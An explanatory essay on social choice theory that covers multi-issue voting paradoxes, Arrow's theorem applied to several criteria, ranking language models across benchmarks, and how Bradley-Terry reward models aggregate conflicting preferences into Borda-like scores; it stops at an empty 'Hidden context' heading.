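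*Ostrogorski's paradox* is more troubling. Suppose two parties, X and Y, disagree on three issues, and five voters side with them as follows:

| Voter | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Party they agree with more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | Y | X |
| 2 | X | Y | X | X |
| 3 | Y | X | X | X |
| 4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y |

Party Y's position wins every issue by 3 to 2, but party X would win an election by 3 to 2. If voters prefer outcomes that match more of their answers, majority preferences also form a cycle. A majority prefers XXY to XXX, XYY to XXY, and YYY to XYY, yet a majority also prefers XXX to YYY.

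The same five voters illustrate a paradox that the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described in 1976, in which most voters are on the losing side on most issues. Here voters 1, 2 and 3 each lose on two issues out of three. Carl Wagner showed in 1983 that this can't happen if the winning side averages at least three quarters of the vote across the issues. If more than half the voters lost on more than half the issues, more than a quarter of all votes would be on the losing side. In the example, the winning side averages only 60 per cent.

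### Taking the median on each attribute

When the issues are amounts, such as budgets, a group can take the median of its members' favourite figures on each one. The three committee members whose ideal changes to spending on parks and roads are (0, 0), (6, 0) and (3, 6) have a median of 3 for parks and 0 for roads. But (3, 0) is not a majority winner, because it loses to (0.6, 1.2):

| Voter | Distance to (3, 0) | Distance to (0.6, 1.2) | Prefers |
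|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at (0, 0) | 3.00 | 1.34 | (0.6, 1.2) |
| 2, at (6, 0) | 3.00 | 5.53 | (3, 0) |
| 3, at (3, 6) | 6.00 | 5.37 | (0.6, 1.2) |

The median is still stable in a more limited sense. No majority will change the parks figure alone or the roads figure alone, since each is the median on its own line. A legislature that only allows proposals to change one budget at a time would therefore stay at (3, 0).

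Taking the median on each issue also resists strategic voting. Voter 2 wants 6 for parks, but claiming to want 100 would leave the median at 3, and claiming less than 3 would lower it. Both advantages depend on preferences being separable and single-peaked on each attribute. If a voter mainly wants to keep total spending down, their favourite figure for parks depends on what the group spends on roads, and they may have a reason to misreport it. According to Lang and Xia, Michel Le Breton and Arunava Sen proved a partial converse in 1999. If preferences are separable and sufficiently varied, any rule that resists strategic voting must settle each issue separately, using a rule for each issue that also resists it.

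The result also depends on how the group divides up the decision. Suppose the same three people vote instead on the total change in spending and on how much more parks should get than roads. Their favourite totals are 0, 6 and 9, with a median of 6. Their favourite differences are 0, 6 and −3, with a median of 0. The outcome is now (3, 3), although nobody's preferences have changed.

### Logically connected questions

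Sometimes the answers to several questions must be logically consistent. In a case from Kornhauser and Sager's 1986 study of courts, a defendant is liable for breach of contract only if a contract prohibited an action and the defendant took it.

| | Did the contract rule it out? | Did the defendant do it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
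| Judge 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority answers contradict each other. The court would find the defendant liable if it voted on the two premises, but not if it voted on the conclusion. The philosopher Philip Pettit named the general problem the *discursive dilemma*.

Condorcet's cycle has the same form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If the three questions are "Is A better than B?", "Is B better than C?" and "Is A better than C?", the judges' answers are those of three voters who rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB. There is also a counterpart to Arrow's theorem. In 2002 Christian List and Pettit proved that for connected questions like these, no rule can do all of the following:

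- accept any set of consistent individual judgements
- always return complete and consistent answers
- treat all individuals alike
- decide every question by the same method, using only people's answers to that question.

Voting only on the premises produces a consistent verdict but breaks the last condition, because the court no longer uses the judges' answers about liability. It also gives judges a reason to misreport their views. Judge 2, who thinks the defendant is not liable, could get that verdict by denying that the defendant did it.

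The majority's answers don't conflict if the judges can be lined up so that, on every question, those who answer yes are all on one side of those who answer no. With an odd number of judges, the majority then agrees with the middle judge on every question, and the middle judge's answers are consistent. This is similar to Black's result for single-peaked preferences.

### Voting in sequence

Voting on one issue at a time and announcing each result before the next vote can prevent some of these problems. If the five residents vote on the pool first, and again answer optimistically, the pool wins by 3 to 2. Four of them then vote against the court, and the town builds only the pool. But if they vote on the court first, the town builds only the court. A majority of 3 to 2 prefers the pool alone to the court alone, and the pool alone is the Condorcet winner. Whoever sets the order can therefore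 prevent the Condorcet winner from being chosen.

Voters can answer each question without guessing if there is an order in which nobody's answer depends on a later question. Lang and Xia show that this condition is much weaker than separability. It does not guarantee honest voting, however. Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2011), in *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes*, give an example with three residents who vote on a pool and then on a court:

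| Resident | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | Court only | Pool only | Neither |
| 2 | Pool only | Both | Court only | Neither |
| 3 | Court only | Neither | Pool only | Both |

If the residents vote honestly, the pool wins and the court then loses. Resident 1 wants a pool whether or not there is a court, but can foresee that the court will lose if the pool wins. By voting against the pool, resident 1 gets the court alone, which that resident prefers to the pool alone.

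Xia and colleagues also worked out how badly sequential voting can turn out when all voters know one another's preferences and plan ahead. With ten issues and at least 201 voters, the winner can be among the last seven of the 1,024 outcomes in every voter's ranking, and there can be 969 other outcomes that every voter prefers to it. This is a worst case, but it shows that well-informed voters don't guarantee a good outcome under sequential voting.

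### Conditional preferences

Voters could instead state how their answers on different issues depend on one another, as in "I want a pool; if we build one, I don't want a court, but otherwise I do." A *conditional preference network*, or CP-net, is a set of such statements and a diagram of which issues depend on which. If each of ten issues depends on at most two others, a voter gives at most 40 answers instead of ranking 1,024 outcomes.

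The drawback of this saving is that the statements directly compare only outcomes that differ on one issue. A group can use them to look for a *local* winner, which is an outcome that no majority wants to change on any single issue. The attribute-by-attribute median is stable in the same way. For the five residents, "pool only" and "court only" are both local winners, and their conditional statements don't determine which of the two the majority prefers. There may also be no local winner. Conitzer, Lang and Xia (2011), in *Hypercubewise Preference Aggregation in Multi-Issue Domains*, showed that if all CP-nets are equally likely, the chance that at least one exists is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent.

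### Voting on a model's principles

Constitutional AI is a method for training a language model to follow a written list of principles, called a constitution. The AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let members of the public help write one. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults proposed statements about how a chatbot should behave and voted on one another's. After moderation, 275 statements remained, and participants cast 38,252 votes to agree, disagree or pass.

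The researchers used software to sort participants into two groups according to how they voted. They scored each statement by estimating the share of each group that agreed with it and multiplying the two shares. If 95 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other agree, for example, the score is 0.38. Instead of adopting every statement with majority support, they took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723.

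This process is considerably stricter than majority rule, though *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes it as a kind of majority rule. The larger group contained about two thirds of the participants, so a statement needed roughly 80 per cent agreement overall to reach the cut-off. If the votes people cast are a good guide to how they would have voted on the other statements, then by Wagner's three-quarters rule it is impossible that most participants disagreed with most of the adopted principles.

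High agreement on each principle does not settle what the model should do when two principles conflict. For example, participants voted on whether an AI should protect free speech even when content is offensive, and on whether it should avoid saying racist or sexist things. Someone can vote for both without showing which they would put first. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model. They found that the model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well at mathematics and language. They did not directly test whether the first model followed the public's principles.

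*Chain of Alignment* (2024) combines the public's wishes with expert judgement. Experts may be better at working out what a broad aim requires in a particular case, but they then make many of the trade-offs that the public did not vote on.

### Too many issues to vote on

Participants in the constitution exercise voted on only about 14 per cent of the statements on average. For a language model, a far larger share of the votes is missing, because every pair of possible responses to a prompt is a separate question about which is better. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) models this as a sampling problem. The data are randomly drawn pairs of a person and an issue, with more important issues more likely to be drawn, and each pair supplies that person's answer on that issue.

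Qiu's majority rule chooses among complete sets of answers rather than settling each issue separately. The candidates come from a fixed list, such as the patterns of behaviour that a model can learn, and the winner is the one that matches the most sampled answers. This prevents incompatible results because an impossible combination is never on the list.

With yes-or-no issues, the number of samples needed depends on how flexible the candidates are, not directly on how many issues there are. Qiu measures flexibility by the *VC dimension*, the largest number of issues on which the candidates between them offer every possible combination of answers. If this number is d, then for some constant c, a sample of

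(c/ε²) × d × (log d + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

answers is enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the winner's average agreement with the population is within 2ε of the best possible. Halving the permitted error therefore requires somewhat more than four times as many answers.

A large sample does not remove the earlier paradoxes, however. Suppose the only candidates are XXX and YYY, and the population is the five voters in Ostrogorski's example. YYY matches 9 of their 15 answers and XXX matches 6, so with a large enough sample, YYY will almost certainly win, although three of the five voters agree more with XXX. The model also gives each person a fixed answer to every issue, which assumes separable preferences. The list of candidates can rule out building both a pool and a court, but the data can't record that someone wants the pool only if there is no court.

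If people rank three or more possible answers to each issue, a version of Arrow's impossibility returns. Qiu adapts the Pareto and independence conditions to large samples and also requires the rule to reach a definite result whenever the population is not evenly split. No rule can meet all these conditions if some issue has three answers such that swapping any two of them in any candidate's ranking always produces another permitted ranking. Restricting the candidates so that no issue has three such answers sometimes makes a satisfactory rule possible, but Qiu leaves open whether it always does.

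## What does Arrow's theorem say when each person judges by several criteria?

Someone who treats criteria as voters, preferring whichever language model does better on most of them, can end up with a majority cycle. *Beyond Arrow* gives a real example with three models, compared by their average accuracy, speed and brevity on MMLU's multiple-choice questions in formal logic.

| Model | Accuracy | Time per answer (seconds) | Length of answer (bytes) |
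|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65% | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 49% | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 does better than Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 does better than GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 does better than GPT-4 on time and length.

Arrow's theorem also applies when one person ranks options by several criteria, because its proof does not depend on the rankings coming from different people. With at least three options and at least two criteria, no rule that uses only the ranking on each criterion can meet all of Arrow's conditions. But a condition that is reasonable for voters may be unreasonable for criteria. People also tend to know more about their own criteria than an election official knows about the voters.

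### Arrow's conditions for criteria

D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2024), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, discuss these conditions to explain words such as "healthy", "athletic" and "democratic", which depend on several criteria. If all the conditions applied to "healthy", we could say that Suzy has a stronger heart than Bill, but never that she is healthier overall. People often make such overall comparisons, so D'Ambrosio and Hedden conclude that at least one condition must fail for most of these words.

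| Condition | What it means for criteria | D'Ambrosio and Hedden's view |
|---|---|---|
| Weak Pareto | An option that is better on every criterion is better overall | Almost beyond dispute |
| Non-dictatorship | No single criterion settles every comparison on which it favours one option | Reasonable for most words |
| Independence | Only the standing of A and B on each criterion matters when comparing A with B | Rather plausible, but less so than weak Pareto |
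| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for every combination of rankings | Open to doubt, but weaker versions also lead to impossibility |
| Ordering | The overall ranking is transitive and leaves no pair unranked | Possible to reject, though they are sympathetic to it |
| Rankings only | The rule ignores how large a difference is and never compares differences across criteria | A good candidate for rejection |

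Some philosophers doubt that a rule has to work for every combination of rankings. Michael Morreau points out that a scientific theory's simplicity cannot change, so a rule for judging theories need not cover cases in which the theories rank differently on simplicity than they actually do. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, reply that people often do not know in advance how options compare, so they need a rule that works whatever they find. They add that impossibility results arise even when the facts are fixed, as long as the options are varied enough and only the criteria affect the overall ranking.

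The case for majority rule is also weaker when the voters are criteria. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule for comparing two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets any shift in opinion break a tie. Fairness to people is a reason to treat voters alike, but it doesn't apply to criteria. Someone who cares far more about accuracy than about length has no reason to count them equally. Unequal votes don't solve the problem, however. If accuracy had 40 per cent of the votes and time and length had 30 per cent each, the cycle among the three models would remain. If accuracy had more than half, it alone would decide every comparison.

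### Several people with several criteria

The political theorist David Miller argued in 1992 that group preferences fail to be single-peaked because people combine several criteria into one ranking. Members of a committee choosing an industrial policy, for example, might weigh economic growth, employment and the environment differently. If they ranked the policies on each criterion separately, the rankings on any one criterion might well be single-peaked, and Black's result would then imply a consistent majority ranking for that criterion.

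List (2002), in *Intradimensional Single-Peakedness and the Multidimensional Arrow Problem*, asked whether a group could then combine the criteria. In his framework, each person ranks the options on each criterion, and a rule combines all these rankings into a single group ranking. Weak Pareto now means that the group ranks A above B if everyone prefers A to B on every criterion. Independence means that the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks those two on each criterion.

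Power over the group's ranking can be concentrated in one person or one criterion. A person is a *dictator* if the group ranks A above B whenever that person prefers A on every criterion. A criterion is *dominant* if the group ranks A above B whenever everyone prefers A on that criterion, regardless of their preferences on the other criteria.

List's first theorem allows every possible combination of rankings. If five people each rank the options on three criteria, there are fifteen unrestricted rankings, just as there would be with fifteen voters. By Arrow's theorem, any rule that meets weak Pareto and independence gives all the power to one person's ranking on one criterion.

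The second theorem assumes that people's rankings on each criterion are single-peaked, as Miller's argument suggests. Any rule that meets weak Pareto and independence still makes one criterion dominant.

The proof starts with a committee whose members all share the same ranking for growth, the same ranking for employment and the same ranking for the environment. Identical rankings are always single-peaked, so the assumption holds. But the three shared rankings can differ from one another in any way, so they are like three voters with unrestricted preferences. By Arrow's theorem, one of them, say the ranking for growth, must decide every comparison.

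List then shows that growth still decides the group's ranking when members disagree about the other criteria. Suppose everyone prefers policy A to policy B on growth. Now add a policy C that everyone ranks between A and B on growth and above both on employment and the environment. The group ranks A above C, because everyone prefers A on growth and C on everything else, and independence lets us treat this like the case of full agreement. The group ranks C above B by weak Pareto, because everyone prefers C to B on every criterion. It must therefore rank A above B, and by independence this holds whether or not C is available.

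Single-peaked rankings make it possible to avoid a dictator. List's example is a *lexicographic hierarchy*, which puts the criteria in a fixed order of importance. The committee takes a majority vote on growth, uses employment only to break ties, and the environment only to break any ties that remain. With an odd number of members and no ties in anyone's rankings, the vote on growth never ties, so employment and the environment have no influence.

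A dominant criterion is less objectionable than a dictator, because a group may agree that one criterion matters most. But people often disagree more about which criteria matter than about how the options compare on each one. List cites a 1987 study of elections suggesting that parties often compete over which issues deserve priority. A committee could instead decide separately on each criterion, but a single choice can affect several criteria at once, as an industrial policy affects growth, employment and the environment.

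List later extended the framework to numerical measures of welfare in *Multidimensional welfare aggregation* (2004). Arrow's other conditions lead to a dictator if we cannot sufficiently compare welfare between people, and to a dominant dimension if we cannot sufficiently compare it between dimensions. A government that wants to avoid both needs to know how an improvement in Ann's health compares with one in Bob's, and how an improvement in health compares with an increase in income.

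### Using more than rankings

Someone choosing between the three language models knows that GPT-4 is 16 percentage points more accurate than Qwen1.5, not just that it ranks higher. If they can also say how many points of accuracy a tenth of a second is worth, they can combine the criteria in a weighted sum. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that such sums can meet all of Arrow's other conditions. Each criterion needs only an *interval scale*, on which differences are meaningful but the zero point is arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius. But the person must be able to compare differences across criteria.

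Suppose we take each model's accuracy and subtract 5 points for each byte in an answer and 5 points for each tenth of a second. GPT-4 then scores 34.7, Qwen1.5 scores 23.0 and GPT-3.5 scores 14.5. If we instead subtract 15 points for each tenth of a second, Qwen1.5 comes first with −9.0, ahead of GPT-4 with −14.4 and GPT-3.5 with −26.5. A weighted sum cannot produce a cycle, but the winner depends on the weights, and Arrow's conditions don't specify how to choose them. D'Ambrosio and Hedden suggest that "healthier" is vague because infinitely many sets of weights fit the way people use the word.

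Multiplying the criteria avoids the need to compare their units, but each criterion must have a *ratio scale*, which is a scale with a meaningful zero, like those for time, length and mass. Lower values are better for time and length, so we can divide by them instead. GPT-4 then scores 0.65 ÷ (0.49 × 1.17), or about 1.13, GPT-3.5 scores 0.98 and Qwen1.5 scores 0.77. Measuring time in milliseconds would divide all three scores by 1,000 and leave their order unchanged.

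Tsui and Weymark proved in 1997 that, if scores are never negative, products of this kind are the only rules that meet weak Pareto, return a full ranking, do not depend on the units and do not jump when scores change slightly. If scores can be negative, the same conditions force one criterion to be a dictator. Someone still has to choose the exponent of each factor in the product, which determines how much that criterion matters. If we square the factor for speed, Qwen1.5 comes first with 2.39, just ahead of GPT-3.5 with 2.38 and GPT-4 with 2.31.

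When no suitable measurements exist, people can grade options in words. Ranking options by their median grade can satisfy versions of Arrow's conditions for voters. *Theory choice with ordinal grading* (Boyer-Kassem, 2026) applies the same idea to scientists who judge theories by criteria such as accuracy, consistency and simplicity. It recommends *Majority Judgment*, a rule developed by Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki that ranks options by median grade and breaks ties by comparing the grades closest to the median.

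In his example, an astronomer around 1600 gives Ptolemy's theory Good for accuracy, Good for consistency with accepted physics and Fair for simplicity. Copernicus's theory gets Good, Bad and Very Good on the same criteria. Both medians are Good, and Ptolemy wins the tie-break because his other grades are closer together. If simplicity counts double, Copernicus wins.

Converting grades to points and averaging them would also avoid Arrow's impossibility, but the points would be arbitrary, and one mistaken grade would always change the average. Majority Judgment uses the median, which is less sensitive to such errors, but people must still be able to compare levels across criteria, so that "Good" for accuracy means as much as "Good" for simplicity. It can also choose an option that is worse on most criteria. If A's grades on three criteria are Very Good, Fair and Fair, and B's are Good, Bad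 and Very Good, A is better on the first two, but B wins because its median is Good and A's is Fair.

When several people grade the same theories, the result can depend on the order in which we take the medians. In another of Boyer-Kassem's examples, three scientists grade a theory on three criteria:

| | Scientist 1 | Scientist 2 | Scientist 3 | Median for the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | Good | Good | Fair | Good |
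| Criterion 2 | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Criterion 3 | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Median for the scientist | Good | Good | Fair | |

The median of the scientists' overall grades is Good, but the median of the community's grades for the three criteria is Fair. A rival theory has the same table with rows and columns exchanged, so its overall grades have a median of Fair and its criterion grades a median of Good. The first theory wins if each scientist reaches an overall grade first, and the rival wins if the community first agrees on a grade for each criterion. This resembles the court that reaches different verdicts depending on whether it votes on the premises or on the conclusion.

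### Criteria measured on different kinds of scale

Hedden and Nebel point out that criteria often have different kinds of scale, while sums, products and grades all assume that every criterion has the same kind. For example, someone might think that a good life consists of pleasure, satisfied desires and the appreciation of beauty. Perhaps one life can contain twice as much pleasure as another, which requires a ratio scale. Perhaps we can compare differences in how well lives satisfy desires, which requires an interval scale. And perhaps we can only rank lives by how much appreciation of beauty they contain.

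A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya makes such cases look hopeless. It applies when criteria fall into two or more groups and we cannot compare criteria in different groups. A rule then has to meet these conditions:

- It returns a full ranking for any set of scores, using nothing but the scores.
- It compares A with B using only the scores of A and B.
- It meets weak Pareto.
- It does not jump in response to tiny changes in the scores.
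- It gives the same ranking if someone rescales the criteria in one group, such as by changing the units.

Khmelnitskaya proved that any such rule uses only one group of criteria and ignores the others, even when they could break ties.

The condition about rescaling causes this. Suppose one model is 10 points more accurate than another but one second slower, and a rule ranks it higher because of its accuracy. If we measure time in hundredths of a second, the difference becomes 100 units, and the ranking must stay the same. The rule uses only the numbers, so it must also rank the more accurate model higher when the delay really is 100 seconds. The same argument applies to a delay of any length.

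Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out a lexicographic hierarchy, because its ranking can jump in response to tiny changes. The smallest difference on the first criterion outweighs any difference on the others. Hedden and Nebel find this too extreme for most purposes. Their example is the philosopher David Lewis's view that the laws of nature are the system that best balances simplicity with information about the world. The laws would contain only logic if simplicity had absolute priority, and would list every fact if information did.

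Hedden and Nebel instead reject the condition about rescaling. They propose that a rule use quantities, such as one second or five kilograms, rather than bare numbers. Changing the unit from seconds to hundredths of a second then makes no difference, because one second is the same quantity as 100 hundredths of a second. The rule can still treat a delay of 100 seconds differently, because that is a different quantity.

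This removes the impossibility but leaves open how to combine the criteria. Hedden and Nebel's example rule, which they do not recommend for any particular purpose, divides quantities by chosen reference amounts and adds the results. The reference amounts work like weights, so someone still has to decide how much of one criterion is worth a given amount of another. Hedden and Nebel think it makes little sense to compare how much a person knows with how much pleasure they feel.

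### Leaving some options unranked

Anyone who cannot make such comparisons can still rank one option above another when the first is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This rule avoids cycles but leaves many pairs unranked, including every pair among the three language models. If the ranking of two options on each criterion were random and independent of the others, one option would be better on every criterion a quarter of the time with three criteria, but only once in 512 times with ten.

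A less drastic approach is to accept a range of weights and rank one option above another only if it scores higher at every weight in the range. If each byte lowers a model's score by 5 points, GPT-4 scores higher than Qwen1.5 as long as each tenth of a second lowers it by less than about 12 points. Someone who sets the time penalty between 5 and 10 points can rank the two models, but someone who sets it between 5 and 15 cannot. D'Ambrosio and Hedden think it is often vague in such cases which option is better, which does not mean that neither is better.

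All these approaches rely on the *Strong Pareto* principle that an option is better overall if it is better on one criterion and at least as good on all the others. Even this principle is controversial. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that more pleasure can make a life worse by unbalancing it. Suppose two lives both score 50 for meaning, but one scores 50 for pleasure and the other scores 100. Strong Pareto implies that the life with more pleasure is better, but Chang thinks it could be worse.

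Hedden and Muñoz (2024), in *Dimensions of Value*, reply that if balance matters, it should be a criterion too. For example, we could score balance as minus twice the gap between pleasure and meaning. The first life then scores 0 for balance and the second scores −100, so Strong Pareto no longer ranks the second life higher. They treat "too much of a good thing" similarly: if courage becomes recklessness beyond some point, the criterion should be closeness to the ideal amount of courage. They also argue that a tiny improvement is still an improvement, even if it seems too small to matter, such as adding two slightly insightful lines to a novel.

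This defence is convincing for many examples, but it makes Strong Pareto less useful in practice. If we can answer every counterexample by adding or redefining a criterion, we cannot apply it until we know the list of criteria is complete. For example, a chatbot that gives more accurate but much longer answers may or may not be an improvement, depending on whether length is on the list.

Strong Pareto also requires that we can compare the options on every criterion. It may seem natural to relax this and say that an option is better if it is better on one criterion and not worse on any other. Hedden and Muñoz use an example based on the work of the philosopher Caspar Hare to show that this leads to cycles. Three people can each live as a professor or as a journalist. Neither life is better than the other, and they are not equally good either, because a slightly better version of one is still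 not better than the other. The criteria are the three people's welfare:

| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Journalist | Professor, slightly better | Professor |
| Person 2 | Professor | Journalist | Professor, slightly better |
| Person 3 | Professor, slightly better | Professor | Journalist |

A is better than B for person 3, B is better than C for person 1, and C is better than A for person 2. In each case, the better option is not worse for anyone else. Someone who skips the criteria on which they cannot compare two options can therefore end up with a cycle. Strong Pareto avoids this by leaving all three pairs unranked.

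Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) raise a related objection to how researchers try to give AI systems human values. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, they argue that a preference ordering leaves out much of what people mean by values such as kindness or fairness, and that giving every outcome a single number ignores the possibility that some values are incommensurable. They propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a general assistant, rather than match people's preferences, and that everyone affected should help negotiate those standards.

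If values are incommensurable, a reward model's scores are misleading, because they make one response better than the other or the two equal. Hedden and Nebel would deny that values are incommensurable, since they favour the view that, of any two options, one is at least as good as the other. But vague comparisons are also a problem, because the scores make them precise. Standards based on roles would not remove the difficulty either, because an assistant should be both honest and kind, and someone still has to decide which matters more when the two conflict.

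### Ranking AI models across many tests

AI researchers face the problem of several criteria whenever they combine many tests into a single ranking of models. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, treated each task as a voter that ranks the AI systems, so scores from different tasks don't have to be put on one scale. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, used Arrow's theorem to explain why such rankings are fragile. They found that the more the model rankings differed between a benchmark's tasks, the more its overall ranking shifted in response to irrelevant changes.

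*Beyond Arrow* gives an example in which adding one model to a ranking reverses the order of two others. On questions about world history, it ranks 15 models by their average position on accuracy, time and length, which is equivalent to using Borda scores. Claude 3 Opus comes third and GPT-3.5 comes fifth. Adding Llama 2, which is less accurate than all 15, puts GPT-3.5 ahead of Claude 3 Opus. Llama 2 is faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowers Claude 3 Opus's position on time but not GPT-3.5's. Adding a single model reversed the order of at least two others in 44 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

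Pairwise majority voting avoids such reversals, because it compares two models without using any others. The remaining danger is a cycle, and *Beyond Arrow* tests for three patterns that rule cycles out:

- **Single-peaked:** the models can be placed along a line on which every criterion's ranking is single-peaked.
- **Group-separable:** any set of three or more models splits into two parts, and each criterion puts one part entirely above the other, though criteria may disagree about which part is better.
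- **Nearly unanimous:** any two criteria disagree about at most one pair of models.

The first two patterns guarantee a consistent ranking only if the number of criteria is odd.

The main test uses 22 language models from 2023 and 2024. It covers 83 selections of models, 42 combinations of criteria and all 57 subjects, which makes 198,702 cases. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 94 per cent of them, compared with 67 per cent for random rankings. Even so, 51 of the 57 subjects had at least one cycle.

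The 94 per cent figure is inflated, however, because four of the six criteria are almost identical measures of accuracy. With two of these and one measure of efficiency, majority voting was consistent 99.9 per cent of the time. When the two accuracy measures agree, they outvote the efficiency measure, so accuracy effectively dominates. With one measure of accuracy and both measures of efficiency, time and length, the figure fell to 81 per cent.

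*Beyond Arrow* also examines two collections of results for simpler machine-learning programs. PMLB covers six programs, judged on accuracy and two kinds of robustness, and OpenML covers seven, judged on accuracy and two kinds of speed. The table shows how often each outcome occurred, with accuracy, time and length as the criteria for MMLU.

| Collection | At least one of the three patterns | Consistent full ranking | One model beats every other |
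|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65% | 81% | 84% |
| PMLB | 27% | 81% | 95% |
| OpenML | 5% | 50% | 76% |

The patterns guarantee a consistent ranking but are far from necessary for one, so checking directly for cycles is more informative in practice. Finding a winner is also easier than ranking all the models. When there is no winner, *Beyond Arrow* recommends a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. In OpenML, 19 of the 80 datasets had no winner, and for 18 of these the shortlist left out at least one program.

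These results show how often majority voting gives a consistent answer, which may still be a poor one. On MMLU's questions about ageing, the following three models have single-peaked rankings, with the June version of GPT-4 in the middle of the line:

| Model | Accuracy | Time per answer (seconds) | Length of answer (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 83.4% | 0.406 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 85.7% | 0.472 | 1.027 |
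| GPT-3.5 | 76.2% | 0.380 | 1.013 |

The June version wins, GPT-3.5 comes second and the November version comes last. Majority voting ranks GPT-3.5 above the November version, even though the November version is 9.4 points more accurate, because the November version takes 0.09 seconds longer and its answers are about a hundredth of a byte longer on average. *Beyond Arrow* suggests counting an important criterion more than once. But counting accuracy twice would only tie these two models, and if it were counted three times, accuracy alone would decide every comparison.

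## What happens when a language model's training turns many preferences into one score?

A reward model gives each response a single number, so its ranking can never contain a cycle, even though the comparisons it is trained on may not fit any ranking. If nothing restricts the scores, training ranks the responses by Borda score, which can put the Condorcet winner second. Real reward models calculate scores from features that many responses share, and this restriction can even reverse a preference that everyone holds.

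### From comparisons to scores

Most developers fit reward models with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the *Bradley-Terry model*, each response y has a score r(y), and the probability that someone prefers y to z depends only on the difference between their scores:

p(y, z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88 per cent.

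Developers adjust the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. They do this by minimising the total *loss*. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the person chose, so it is 0.13 if that probability was 88 per cent and 2.13 if it was 12 per cent. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method treats labellers as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared standard, much as Condorcet treated jurors.

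To see what the method does when people really disagree, take one prompt with m possible responses. Suppose developers have unlimited data, people compare every pair equally often, and each response can have any score. Let S(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z.

1. If we raise r(y) slightly, the loss from comparing y with z changes at the rate p(y, z) − S(y, z). It falls if the model underestimates how often y wins and rises if the model overestimates it.
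2. At the minimum, these changes cancel out for every response. The sum of p(y, z) over all the other responses z therefore equals the sum of S(y, z).
3. Dividing both sums by m − 1 gives y's average win rate. The left side is the rate that the model predicts, and the right side is the actual rate, which is y's Borda score.
4. Now add one half to both sums, for an imaginary contest between y and itself. The left side then compares r(y) with the same m scores whichever response y is, so it depends only on r(y) and rises with it. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher r(y).

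The equation in step 2 goes back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929. Under this equation, a response that wins all its comparisons would need an infinite score, so theorists add a small penalty for large scores. The penalty leaves the ranking unchanged.

### A Condorcet winner in second place

Suppose three people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and two people rank them B, C, A. A is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others by 3 to 2. But B has the highest Borda score, which is the average share of people who prefer a response to each of the others. B scores 0.7, A scores 0.6 and C scores 0.2. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores also put B first, with about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C.

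| Comparison | Share of people | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

Each response's average win rate is correct, but all three individual figures are wrong, and the first is on the wrong side of one half.

A reasonable argument for B is that nobody ranks it last, whereas two of the five people rank A last. If A's three supporters like B almost as much and the other two strongly dislike A, B is the better choice overall. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's rule as favouring broad acceptance over deep support.

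*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same example, with colours as the options, to argue against Borda's rule. A majority ranks A first, but B leads because the comparisons include C, a response that everyone likes less than B. If developers left C out, A would win by 3 to 2. When A and B are equally common among the responses that people compare, B comes first only if C makes up more than a fifth of those responses. The result therefore depends on which responses the developers happened to sample, a choice that doesn't reflect what people want.

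Favoring broadly accepted answers may also make chatbots bland. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that answers that feel like "the safe average" could come partly from this loss, not only from safety training. This is plausible, but the Borda result alone doesn't show how much of the blandness comes from the loss.

The next stage of training can magnify a small difference in scores. Developers reward the language model for high-scoring responses but penalise it for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each response y by e^(β × r(y)), where r(y) is the response's score and a larger β means a weaker penalty, then rescales the results to add up to one. If A, B and C start out equally likely and β is 1, the trained model gives B 51 per cent of the time and A 38 per cent. If β is 5, it gives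 B 82 per cent of the time and A 18 per cent, even though most people prefer A.

### Hidden context

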